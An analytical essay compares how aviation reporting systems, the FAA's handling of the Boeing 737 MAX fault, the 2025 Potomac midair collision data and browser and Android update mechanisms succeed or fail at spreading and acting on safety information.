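ASIAS explains almost none of the fall. According to CAST's own history, it had already reported an 83 percent reduction in the fatal accident rate in the autumn of 2007, just as ASIAS was starting. ASRS had been running for 22 years by 1998. Its alerts probably prevented some accidents, but its existence cannot explain why the rate fell so much after that year. The airlines' own reporting programmes fit the dates better, but little of what they collected was pooled nationally. As late as 2009, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for analysing ASAP reports to find warning signs of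 accidents.

Warning equipment is a strong rival explanation. The FAA says that two generations of ground proximity warning systems helped cut the rate of airliners flying into terrain from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million. That is a fall of at least 85 percent in what had been the leading kind of airliner accident, although part of it came before 1998. The FAA dates the rule requiring the newer system to 2002, in the middle of the decade in question. A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, that killed 159 people prompted the rule.

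CAST is the strongest example among the shared programmes because its members pooled their expertise and agreed on remedies for the whole industry. But much of that work began with accident investigations, so it is better evidence for learning together after a crash than for catching faults beforehand.

The effect of any one programme is hard to measure because fatal airline accidents are so rare. Suppose airlines average two a year and a new programme halves the rate. A year with no fatal accident would occur 37 percent of the time if the programme worked, but also 14 percent of the time if it did nothing. Over ten years, the expected totals would be 10 and 20, which analysts could usually tell apart. But by then the airlines would have new aircraft, new equipment and new rules, and any of these might explain the difference.

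Analysts would like to use minor incidents instead, since there are many more of them. The National Research Council warned that nobody had shown that changes in the rate of incidents, or even of nonfatal accidents, predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. This makes it hard to prove that aviation is becoming safer by counting near misses, but it matters less when trying to fix a particular hazard. The United crew's descent, for example, was an obvious warning about that landing approach.

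Voluntary reports are especially poor for calculating rates, because the people who file them are not a random sample. Some people don't know about the system or don't think an incident is serious enough to report, and others file mainly to obtain immunity. Reports to NASA's ASRS fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic had reduced flying. When they surged in 2023, NASA took the increase as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. NASA may be right, but more reports could also mean more hazards. Charles Billings, who helped design ASRS, thought its value lay in careful study of the narratives, not in counting them.

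Flight recorders avoid some of these problems by recording every flight on a suitably equipped aircraft, whether or not the crew think anything went wrong. An airline can then calculate the number of events per flight. But a national rate is reliable only if the airlines and aircraft that contribute data resemble those that do not.

### Inspectors outside the pool

In 2009, 35 years after Flight 514, useful safety information could still remain with one airline when another needed it. When a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo that year, the airline had no working programme for analysing flight data. The NTSB noted that Colgan might have benefited from what other operators knew about the same aircraft, including its stall warnings. Congress ordered an audit of ASIAS after the crash.

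The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) reported that ASIAS had 44 member airlines and received confidential safety data from 95 percent of large-airline operations. But analysts had recorder data for only about 41 percent of operations, and none for some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. One airline captured only 60 to 75 percent of its recorder data because it lacked the maintenance staff to download the rest.

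The FAA hoped that ASIAS would eventually predict risks before they led to incidents, but the auditors found that this was still several years away. They also found that only five of the 76 safety enhancements CAST had identified since 2007 came from confidential ASIAS data. But by 2018, according to the FAA, CAST had based its last 22 enhancements on ASIAS data. This is good evidence that the pooled data influenced decisions, though it does not show how many accidents those decisions prevented.

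The auditors' other main criticism was that the FAA did not let its own inspectors use the confidential data to oversee airlines. Only about 70 accounts gave FAA staff access to such data. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS, 74 percent said national trends would improve their work. For example, an inspector who learned that other airlines were having trouble with a type of aircraft could check whether the airline under inspection had the same problem. The FAA had promised to share trends by 2010 but later postponed this to 2015.

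The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found in a follow-up that ASIAS included data from 41 airlines by September 2020, which the FAA said represented 99 percent of air carrier operations. The FAA did not expect to fully integrate predictive capabilities until 2025. It also lacked a robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis, and its inspectors still had no access to national trends.

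In its defence, the FAA says airlines share information because they trust the agency not to use it against them. Participation is voluntary, and the FAA told the auditors in 2013 that it had historically been unable to get much of this material. The airlines' early refusal to let data leave their own servers supports that argument. An airline that expected its candid reports to bring extra inspections would have good reason to send fewer, and the other participants would learn less.

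Confidentiality is a good reason to keep an inspector from searching a particular airline's records, but a weaker reason to withhold national trends. The auditors asked for combined figures that did not identify anyone, and the FAA agreed to provide them. A trend for an aircraft that only one or two airlines fly could still identify them. Some airlines are willing to share more. According to the FAA, one major carrier gave the agency's inspectors unrestricted access to dozens of its event databases because it expected help correcting inadvertent violations instead of punishment for them.

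Secrecy also limits scrutiny by journalists, independent researchers and passengers. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (August 2025) proposed protecting more safety-team material from public disclosure. If the people who control a pool of data overlook a warning or fail to act on it, outsiders may not find out until after an accident. The 2025 midair collision in Washington made that concern more pressing.

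A newer audit of the FAA's oversight of United found a related weakness, though it did not examine ASIAS. Fortune (2026) reported that inspectors needed better training in how to obtain and use the airline's safety data. Without that training, they could not fully evaluate maintenance problems or trends in risk, so they might miss a warning even in data they had permission to see.

### Separate airlines with shared records

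If United and TWA had been one company, United's notice would presumably have reached the crew of Flight 514. This is a fair argument for a single operator, but rival airlines have since gained much of the same benefit by pooling their reports, while still choosing their own aircraft, training their own crews and writing many of their own procedures. The successes of ASRS and ASIAS are therefore evidence for sharing reports among competitors, and only indirect evidence for a single operator.

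Sharing reports among independent airlines takes time and loses detail. A single operator could study its own records without removing company names or persuading dozens of competitors to contribute. Airlines can also reject a change that CAST recommends, although the FAA expects them to have considered the risk and may inspect them more closely if they have not.

The FAA can impose central correction when it thinks voluntary action is too slow or uneven. After Flight 514, it required warning equipment on every airliner and told controllers to include altitude limits in the kind of clearance that had misled the crew. Both changes protected passengers on airlines that had never reported the problem. But a central regulator's failure to act can also affect every airline, as it did when the FAA left the ambiguous wording in use.

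Competing airlines often buy the same aircraft, so having many airlines provides less variation than one might expect. Airlines around the world, for example, flew the Boeing 737 MAX with the same flawed flight-control software. Different training may help one airline's pilots cope with a fault that another's cannot, but it does not remove the fault.

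## The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months because the same software forced their noses down after a sensor failed. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people aboard died. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. Boeing and the FAA had identified the fault within days of the first crash, but they let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

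Much of what is known about the period between the two crashes comes from internal documents and interviews in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and they harshly criticize both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration.

### One sensor and a repeating command

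The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing needed it because the MAX was an old design with new engines. In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new competitor, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sat so low that Boeing had to mount these engines farther forward and higher on the wings. When the nose was already high, their thrust tended to raise it further, which could make the aircraft stall, meaning its wings lose lift. MCAS was supposed to prevent this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

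A single bad sensor could start the following sequence:

1. The sensor gave a falsely high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Each MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between the left and the right.
2. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down for up to 10 seconds.
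3. The pilots could reverse the movement with electric switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go.
4. This continued until the pilots used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric controls.

The same false reading also made the control column shake, as it does before a stall, and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's March 2016 request to leave it out. Boeing maintains that it never hid MCAS and that it told regulators and customers about it by name.

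Boeing used one sensor because its engineers did not consider an unwanted activation dangerous enough to require a second. They assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a familiar emergency, and respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result.

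MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to lower speeds, but it did not repeat its analysis of component failures. An engineer had asked about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor in December 2015. When faulty readings came up again in June 2016, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

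Boeing also had a safer version of MCAS, on a refuelling tanker it built for the US Air Force. The tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and a pilot could override it by pulling back on the column. Boeing could therefore compare the two designs, yet it put the weaker one on the 737 MAX.

### Four months with a known fault

Another Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault on the flight before the accident and landed safely. A shared reporting system such as ASRS could hardly have helped in the short time between the two flights.

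Boeing and the FAA first responded quickly to the crash. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. The FAA warned that one faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash, and told pilots to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The directive did not name MCAS because an FAA manager had removed the name from the draft. The agency's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that an unfamiliar term might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, told Congress that the directive was "clearly insufficient". It required no training, and the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser.

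Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after many had asked for more information. Most MAX pilots had never heard of it. On November 27 a Boeing official told the union for American Airlines pilots that new software might be ready in "six weeks-ish".

The FAA was still learning how the system worked. Its engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions in early January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. In February they drafted a review that found no breach of the rules. FAA managers were still considering the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

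Boeing's position also changed little. In late January it told the FAA that MCAS did not affect flight safety and proposed that pilots read written material about it, with no simulator training. On February 14 the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387 aircraft at 59 airlines.

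A second software error shows that a central operator may know about a fault for years without correcting it. Every MAX was supposed to warn its pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked on fewer than 20 percent of the planes. Boeing had known this since August 2017. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the problem until after the Lion Air crash.

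### An estimate of 15 more crashes

On December 3, 2018, FAA staff estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, even with the emergency directive in force. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the figure as 15.4 crashes. The calculation assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a life of 30 years according to the House committee, or about 45 according to Marco Eagle. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that it also assumed 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within 10 seconds.

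The FAA expected Boeing to have a remedy by July 2019, so it had accepted the risk until then, not all 15 crashes. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes is one for every 9,400 aircraft-years. A fleet of 400 would therefore have had about a 3 percent chance of a crash in eight months, or about 2 percent if each aircraft lasted 45 years.

But that figure depends almost entirely on how well pilots are assumed to handle a sensor failure. If only one crew in 100 crashes after one, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 sensor failures, roughly three of them in those eight months. Had the FAA assumed that one crew in ten would crash, the chance of a crash by July would have been about 25 percent, and had it assumed one in two, about 75 percent.

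The little evidence available suggested that the FAA's assumed failure rate of one crew in 100 was far too low. One of the two Lion Air crews had crashed, though neither had seen the directive. The Boeing test pilot had also reacted too slowly, but the FAA apparently did not know that. The Ethiopian crew then crashed with the directive in force, although under the FAA's assumption it had only a 1 percent chance of failing.

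It is unclear how far up the agency the estimate went. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office saw it on December 11, but Bahrami said a year later that he was not familiar with the details. An expert panel for the National Academies of Sciences later recommended 13 improvements to the FAA's method. The agency declined to discuss the December estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

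### The order of the groundings

After the second crash, regulators had to decide whether to act before anyone had established the cause.

| March 2019 | Decisions |
|---|---|
| 10th | Ethiopian Airlines grounds its own MAXs |
| 11th | China issues the first national grounding order. The FAA tells other countries that it has no data on which to act |
| 12th | By now Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore have also grounded the MAX. At 6:10 p.m. the FAA says it has no basis for doing so |
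| 13th | The FAA grounds the MAX at 3 p.m. |

The FAA was the last major regulator to act, as NBC San Diego reported. It defended the delay by saying it was waiting for evidence that linked the crashes. It received preliminary flight data on March 11, but these were too rough to compare with the Lion Air records, according to Airlinerwatch (2023). Officials were also hearing that the aircraft's configuration suggested MCAS was not involved. On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flight paths were similar. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Bahrami then told the acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, that they needed to ground the fleet.

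CNN (2023) reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that the FAA had followed its usual process, but called that process outdated. Reuters reported in *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* that FAA officials had been frustrated that other countries were acting before they had data connecting the crashes. The officials' frustration was reasonable because the countries that acted first, though right about the MAX, could have been wrong.

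Some of the FAA's engineers wanted to ground it too. On March 12 one of them drafted an estimate that put the chance of another accident within 60 days at 25 percent. The risk was more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. Nobody completed the draft or sent it to managers for review, because the detailed flight data had not arrived.

A regulator could also have found good reason to act without knowing the cause. The MAX had roughly two fatal crashes in a million flights before it was grounded, compared with one in ten million for the previous 737, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. On these unofficial figures, one crash could easily have been bad luck, but a plane as safe as the previous 737 would have had only about a 1 in 200 chance of two or more in that many flights.

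On the evening of March 12, Elwell pointed instead to combined data from airlines and pilots, which showed "no systemic performance issues". But U.S. airlines had only 74 MAXs, and both crashes had happened abroad. Those 74 aircraft would have had less than one sensor failure a year at the rate implied by the December estimate, so a pool of U.S. records such as ASIAS could easily have contained no sign of the fault.

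### How much the other regulators corrected

China and the countries that followed it corrected the error before the FAA did, but by two days at most. If the risk of a third crash was 25 percent over 60 days, it was about half a percent a day for the worldwide fleet. At that rate, grounding the four fifths of the fleet outside American airlines for two days reduced the chance of a third crash by less than one percentage point.

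An earlier grounding could have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight. But no national regulator ordered one in the four months after the Lion Air crash, although the FAA's directive was public and newspapers in several countries had described MCAS. Most regulators probably relied on the same information from Boeing and the FAA. Having many regulators adds little protection if they all trust the same mistaken assumption about pilots.

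The groundings by other countries' regulators would have been more useful if the evidence from Ethiopia had taken weeks to arrive instead of three days. The FAA might then have kept waiting while most of the world's MAXs were already grounded. A flight between two countries needs permission from both, so either can stop it. This makes unnecessary groundings more likely, but a regulator can lift one within days.

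The FAA acted faster in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737-9 near Portland, Oregon. By its own account, the agency grounded the model "within hours", though the visible damage made that decision easier.

### Repair time and the Airbus alternative

The FAA let the MAX fly again on November 18, 2020. Almost two years earlier, Boeing had suggested that the fix would take six weeks, though it may have meant only the time needed to finish the software. More software errors and manufacturing defects were found during the grounding and also needed attention. Even so, the repair took about three times as long as the FAA had assumed in December 2018. Harm after detection grows in proportion to repair time, so an aircraft that seems safe enough to fly for eight months may not be safe enough for 24. At the sensor failure rate the FAA used, a fleet of 400 would have had eight or nine failures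 in 24 months.

Because every MAX ran the same software, having 59 separate airlines gave passengers little protection. The airlines trained their own pilots, but they could not train them to handle a system they did not know about. When the fault became undeniable, regulators had to ground every MAX at once.

Airbus's A320 was a separate design without MCAS, so airlines could keep flying it, along with older 737s. Passengers had fewer flights and seats, but air travel continued. Airlines that had ordered MAXs were hit harder, because they could not quickly replace them with Airbuses or retrain their pilots. Boeing's MAX deliveries fell from 256 in 2018 to 57 in 2019, while Airbus delivered 642 A320-family aircraft that year. If the MAX fleet had reached 4,800 aircraft, grounding it would have been far more disruptive, and regulators might have hesitated longer.

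Competition with Airbus also helped cause the fault, because it led Boeing to modify an old aircraft in a hurry and made cheap training a selling point. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator sessions. In 2013 a Boeing employee recorded the concern that calling MCAS a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact".

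## The 2025 midair collision in Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The FAA already had years of radar data showing helicopters and airliners passing close together near the airport, whereas American safety records may have contained no sign of the 737 MAX's fault before its second crash.

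PSA Airlines was flying the jet for American. The crew had planned to land on the main runway, but the controller asked them to switch to runway 33, which aircraft approach across the river. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published helicopter route along the east bank that ran beneath that approach. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter above the bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal descent.

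The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, described the last radio exchanges to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that the crew had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes pilots responsible for avoiding an aircraft they can see. But the jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark, and the instructor probably picked out the wrong one. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone switch, which blocked most of the instruction. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low.

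### Who could see the close encounters

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, had the most information. One of its systems, ARIA, automatically searched radar data for risky encounters. Another, PDARS, reconstructed flight paths, and the FAA used it mainly to study efficiency. The organization also received controllers' reports, some pilots' reports, and analyses from ASIAS, the shared airline database.

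PSA had its own pilots' reports and flight recorder data. It could also compare itself with other airlines through ASIAS, after a delay of three to six months. It had no access to the radar measurements in ARIA or PDARS, and it had not noticed an unusual risk of collision with helicopters.

The Army knew much less, although military flights made up 79 percent of the traffic on the helicopter routes near the airport. It did not belong to ASIAS or ask the FAA for data, and it used its helicopters' recorders only for maintenance. Its near-miss system contained no reports from the area. The FAA had not designed Route 4's maximum altitude to keep helicopters clear of landing aircraft, but several Army pilots believed that staying below it would do so. In the 13 months before the collision, half of the 523 helicopters that flew the northern part of the route exceeded the maximum altitude at least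 once.

Police and medical helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off collision alerts in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. This is good evidence that telling people about an incident can correct some errors without a central decision about what they should do.

The NTSB, the main outside check on the FAA, could request ASIAS data only about particular airline accidents, and only with the ASIAS board's approval. It therefore could not search the data for hazards that had not yet caused an accident.

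### From 390 a month to one a year

After the collision, ASIAS analysts examined 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 events in which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Homendy released the figures six weeks after the collision and told reporters that the FAA could have used the same data, according to Michigan Public's *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision* (2025).

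Other records gave very different totals. They cover different periods, but that explains little of the variation.

| Type of event near the airport | Source | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | Radar | 390 a month |
| Alert warning an airline crew of a nearby helicopter | Airliners' recorders | 111 a month |
| Alert telling an airline crew to climb or descend, whatever caused it | Ground receivers | 15 a month |
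| Airliner and helicopter within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | Radar | 2.2 a month |
| Alert telling an airline crew to climb or descend because of a helicopter | Airliners' recorders | 1.6 a month |
| Airline pilot's report of a close call with a helicopter | Airlines' reporting programmes | 18 a year |
| Report of a close call between an airplane and a helicopter | NASA's ASRS | 0.9 a year |

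Price (2026), who led the NTSB's safety-data group, told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later estimates of close encounters had conflicted. Investigators asked the FAA how it defined a close encounter and learned that it had no standard definition. Each system used its own distances, area and type of event, so two analysts could both count correctly and get different totals.

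The 15 alerts a month, for example, include alerts triggered by other airplanes, a qualification that Price's slides omit. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in 123 of the 366 alerts, and 56 of those 123 involved a helicopter.

### Why the count was not a warning

Nobody had calculated the total of 15,214 before the collision, because the FAA did not routinely add up its proximity data. The total would have been hard to interpret anyway. Controllers normally had to keep a jet and a helicopter at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, but visual separation has no minimum distance, and radar data do not show whether pilots were using it. A former manager said the tower relied on pilots to separate themselves visually "99% of the time", so most of the 15,214 encounters were probably within the rules.

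The events amounted to 1.6 percent of operations at Reagan National, but nobody had the same figure for other airports, so analysts could not tell whether the airport was unusually dangerous or just busy.

None of the 85 closest encounters, which made up only 0.009 percent of operations, ended in a collision. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a collision risk as high as 3.5 percent per encounter. There were about 26 such encounters a year, so a risk that high would mean nearly one collision a year.

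The FAA and ASIAS compared collision risk across airports, but Reagan National did not stand out. Their analyses combined all the traffic at each airport instead of examining helicopters separately. The rate of alerts telling pilots to climb or descend was also misleading. From February 2020 to February 2025, airliners near Reagan National received 13.9 of these alerts per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th out of 257.

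The equipment suppresses these alerts below 900 feet during a descent to avoid false alarms, and jets landing on runway 33 crossed Route 4 well below that height. Recruiting more airlines to ASIAS would therefore not have revealed any of these alerts at the crossing. ASIAS had detected some risk farther from the airport, where jets were higher. Milder alerts that only warn of nearby traffic still work at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them.

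ARIA was better suited to finding the hazard because it measured the distance between aircraft directly. It produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed these mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, which was a poor way to find this hazard because the rules allowed helicopters to fly beneath landing jets. They classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers reported close calls during that period. The reviewers did not normally look up the pilots' and controllers' reports.

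### What the tower's controllers proposed

Controllers at the airport identified the conflict in 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and formed a working group on helicopters. Members later told the NTSB that the group had proposed moving this part of Route 4 east, over Interstate 295 and away from the approach to runway 33. One recalled hearing that the FAA could not remove the route because of security or the continuity of government. The NTSB found no documents recording the proposals or any replies, so this account depends on what people remembered after the 2025 collision.

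A second proposal is better documented. In 2022 the group used ARIA reports to identify three "hotspots" where it thought pilots and controllers should be especially alert, and asked the FAA to mark them on the helicopter chart. One covered the place where the two aircraft later collided. The manager of the FAA's charting office testified that the office received the request in 2023. The office adopted the group's changes to zone boundaries, which were meant to reduce noise, but rejected the hotspots because its specifications allowed them only for ground movements.

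Helicopter operators had also raised concerns. A local police pilot's unit had worked with the controllers for years. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) criticises the FAA for not acting on controllers' and operators' recommendations about known areas of conflict.

Another rejected request might have reduced the use of runway 33. Controllers were diverting about 7 percent of northbound landings to it, often to make room for departures from the main runway. In May 2023 the controllers who guided aircraft towards the airport asked to cut its maximum good-weather arrival rate from 36 an hour to 32. The tower's operations manager said district management called the request "too political". Three weeks after the collision, the FAA cut the rate to 30.

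### Pooling, analysis or authority

The FAA was already close to being a single operator of this airspace. It drew the helicopter routes, ran the control tower and held the radar data, so a failure to pool data does not explain why it left Route 4 in place. Its analysis was poor, but the controllers had found the hazard without a national comparison. They lacked the authority to move the route or even print a warning on the chart.

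The NTSB's findings support this view. Its statement of probable cause includes the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. The board lists the lack of effective data sharing only as a contributing factor. It also concludes that the Air Traffic Organization "was made aware of" the risk and had several opportunities to identify it.

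In the FAA's defence, a large agency receives many local proposals and cannot accept them all. Moving a route that the military used would have had drawbacks, and only a small share of landings conflicted with it. But marking three hotspots would have taken very little effort, and the charting office rejected them because of a rule about chart symbols, without finding that the danger was small. The FAA also removed this part of Route 4 from its charts within seven weeks of the collision, so any security objections could be overcome.

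Better analysis could still have made the controllers' request harder to refuse. They were asking senior managers to act on a near miss and their judgement. If Reagan National had far more close encounters than similar airports, a comparison showing this would have given those managers a reason to overrule the objections. Under its own rules, the FAA also had to review every helicopter chart each year, but it could not document any such review for Washington. In a proper review, someone would have had to decide whether the route was safe.

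Pooling mattered more for the Army, which could have changed its own practices without waiting for the FAA. The NTSB thinks the Army would probably have discovered the altitude violations if it had analysed its flight data. The Army could also have copied safer rules from other operators. A representative of police and medical operators said their procedures prohibited flying beneath an airplane on final approach, whereas some Army pilots had occasionally descended to pass under one. The Coast Guard told its crews to avoid the stretch of river beside the airport when airline traffic was heavy.

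These differences are the kind of variation that Alchian thought could correct errors. But none of the operators had suffered a collision there, so the Army had no obvious reason to think the others' rules were better. Regular notices about close encounters might have given the Army such a reason.

### Single alerts and national totals

The NTSB had earlier disagreed with airlines and the FAA about whether it was better to investigate individual encounters or study them in bulk. From March 2010, the NTSB required aircraft operators to report certain collision alerts so that it could investigate the most serious. Airlines and the FAA had urged it to rely on their shared data instead, and many critics called the new reports an unnecessary duplication. Rosenkrans (2011) explained in *Declaration of Independence* that the board refused to join ASIAS because its job included overseeing the FAA.

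The board received about 950 reports in the first year and examined 260 more closely. The best-known investigation concerned an Airbus and a small cargo plane that took off from parallel runways at Minneapolis. The controller assumed that the cargo pilot would turn at once, but the pilot delayed the turn, and the controller did not notice the aircraft converging. The Airbus crew climbed to avoid a collision. Controllers received three local directives before the NTSB had finished investigating. By contrast, Rosenkrans noted that large-scale analysis could take years to produce a remedy, as ASIAS's later work on Denver's approaches did.

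Investigators working quickly can often explain why two aircraft came too close, but they can learn little from one event about how often this happens there or elsewhere. The 260 reports did not reveal any places where alerts were unusually common, and the head of the NTSB's aviation office said each event was unique, which made it hard to see what needed improvement.

At Reagan National, the FAA needed both methods. Nobody could have investigated 390 encounters a month, but the narrower definition yields about two, which a small team could have managed. The team could have replayed the radar and interviewed the pilots to find out whether they had seen each other. A definition of a close encounter is therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, as well as for comparing airports.

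### A public database and prompt notice

The NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA in its final report. One, A-26-37, calls for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of where such encounters happen. A pilots' union, an airline or a journalist could then look for clusters without the FAA's permission. The usual argument for keeping safety reports confidential hardly applies to radar data, because radar records an encounter whether or not anyone reports it.

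The definition would need to include low altitudes, which the collision alerts exclude, or the database could make a dangerous approach look safe. It would also need to separate encounters between helicopters and airplanes from other kinds. Even with a good database, the FAA would not have to move a route.

Under recommendation A-26-38, the FAA would notify everyone involved in a near midair collision, or in an alert telling pilots to climb or descend, while the relevant data are still available. Speed matters because analysts who tried to trace the 366 alerts afterwards found no matching aircraft for 128 of them. Prompt notice would also let an operator correct its own procedures, as the helicopter operator did, even if the FAA did nothing more.

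The FAA has acted on some of the lessons. It has used radar data to look for conflicts on helicopter routes at other airports, and it later removed all of Route 4 from its charts. But in September 2026 the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to safety recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. It is unclear from the total how the board judged the responses on the database and prompt notice. In November 2026 the National Academies warned of continuing risks at the airport and called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of its capacity (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

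## Browser patches and the CrowdStrike outage

Browsers and phones send their version number to the companies that make their software, so those companies can measure how quickly a fix reaches a fleet. Several researchers have used these records to compare updates that one company installs everywhere with updates that depend on someone else to act. Delays matter because criminals can use a known hole in a browser to infect a computer that merely visits a hostile website.

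Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, compared four browsers using the logs of Google's web servers. They counted each browser once a day and calculated the share of each major version's users who were running its newest release. Chrome checked for updates every five hours and installed them without asking, and users could not turn this off. The other browsers required users to do more to update.

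| Browser | What the user had to do | Share on the newest release after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Restart the browser at some point | 97% |
| Firefox | Accept a prompt and restart | 85% |
| Safari | Approve the update, usually with others for the Mac | 53% |
| Opera | Reinstall the browser, making about ten decisions | 24% |

These are the best results among each browser's recent releases. Internet Explorer is missing because it did not disclose its minor version number.

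Some of Chrome's lead may reflect its users, who had all recently chosen to install a browser that was only months old. Duebendorfer also worked for Google. But Safari's figures also suggest that the way a browser updates affects how many users update. When Apple began to require a recent version of the Mac operating system, the share of Safari users with the newest release after three weeks fell to at most 33 percent.

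Firefox was ahead of Chrome for the first five days, probably because it prompted people to restart. Chrome users could run an old version for weeks without knowing a new one was ready. Google could also limit how many browsers were notified of an update at once, which may have slowed Chrome's early updates.

Each browser had one developer who wrote all its fixes, so the study compares ways of distributing fixes, not ways of finding them. It is good evidence that fixes get installed sooner when users aren't asked to do anything.

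### Android's intermediaries

On Android phones, the delay came mostly from companies. Google released a new version of the operating system, the phone's manufacturer adapted it, and the network operator might then test it or ask for changes. Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, measured the result with an app that volunteers had installed on 20,400 devices from about 300 manufacturers, across more than 1,400 networks.

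The researchers chose 11 critical vulnerabilities that affected Android regardless of who made the phone. Excluding devices whose status was unclear, an average of 87.7 percent had at least one of these vulnerabilities between July 2011 and July 2015. The average device received 1.26 updates a year. The 87.7 percent includes every phone that criminals could have attacked, whether or not they did. The data came from volunteers, who tended to have newer versions of Android than other users, so the percentage among all Android devices was probably higher.

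Google's Nexus phones, which received updates directly from Google, were free of the 11 vulnerabilities on 39 percent of the days recorded, compared with 10 percent for other phones. Removing the intermediaries evidently helped, but Nexus phones were still insecure most of the time. Google could also be slow. It took an average of 137 days to include a new release of Linux, on which Android is built, in an Android version.

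To find out who was causing the delay, the researchers looked at how updates spread among phones of the same model. Half the phones of a model had a new version within 30 days of its first appearance on one of them, but across all models, a new version of Android took 350 days to reach half the phones. Most of the delay therefore came before the manufacturer released the update, when users could not have shortened it.

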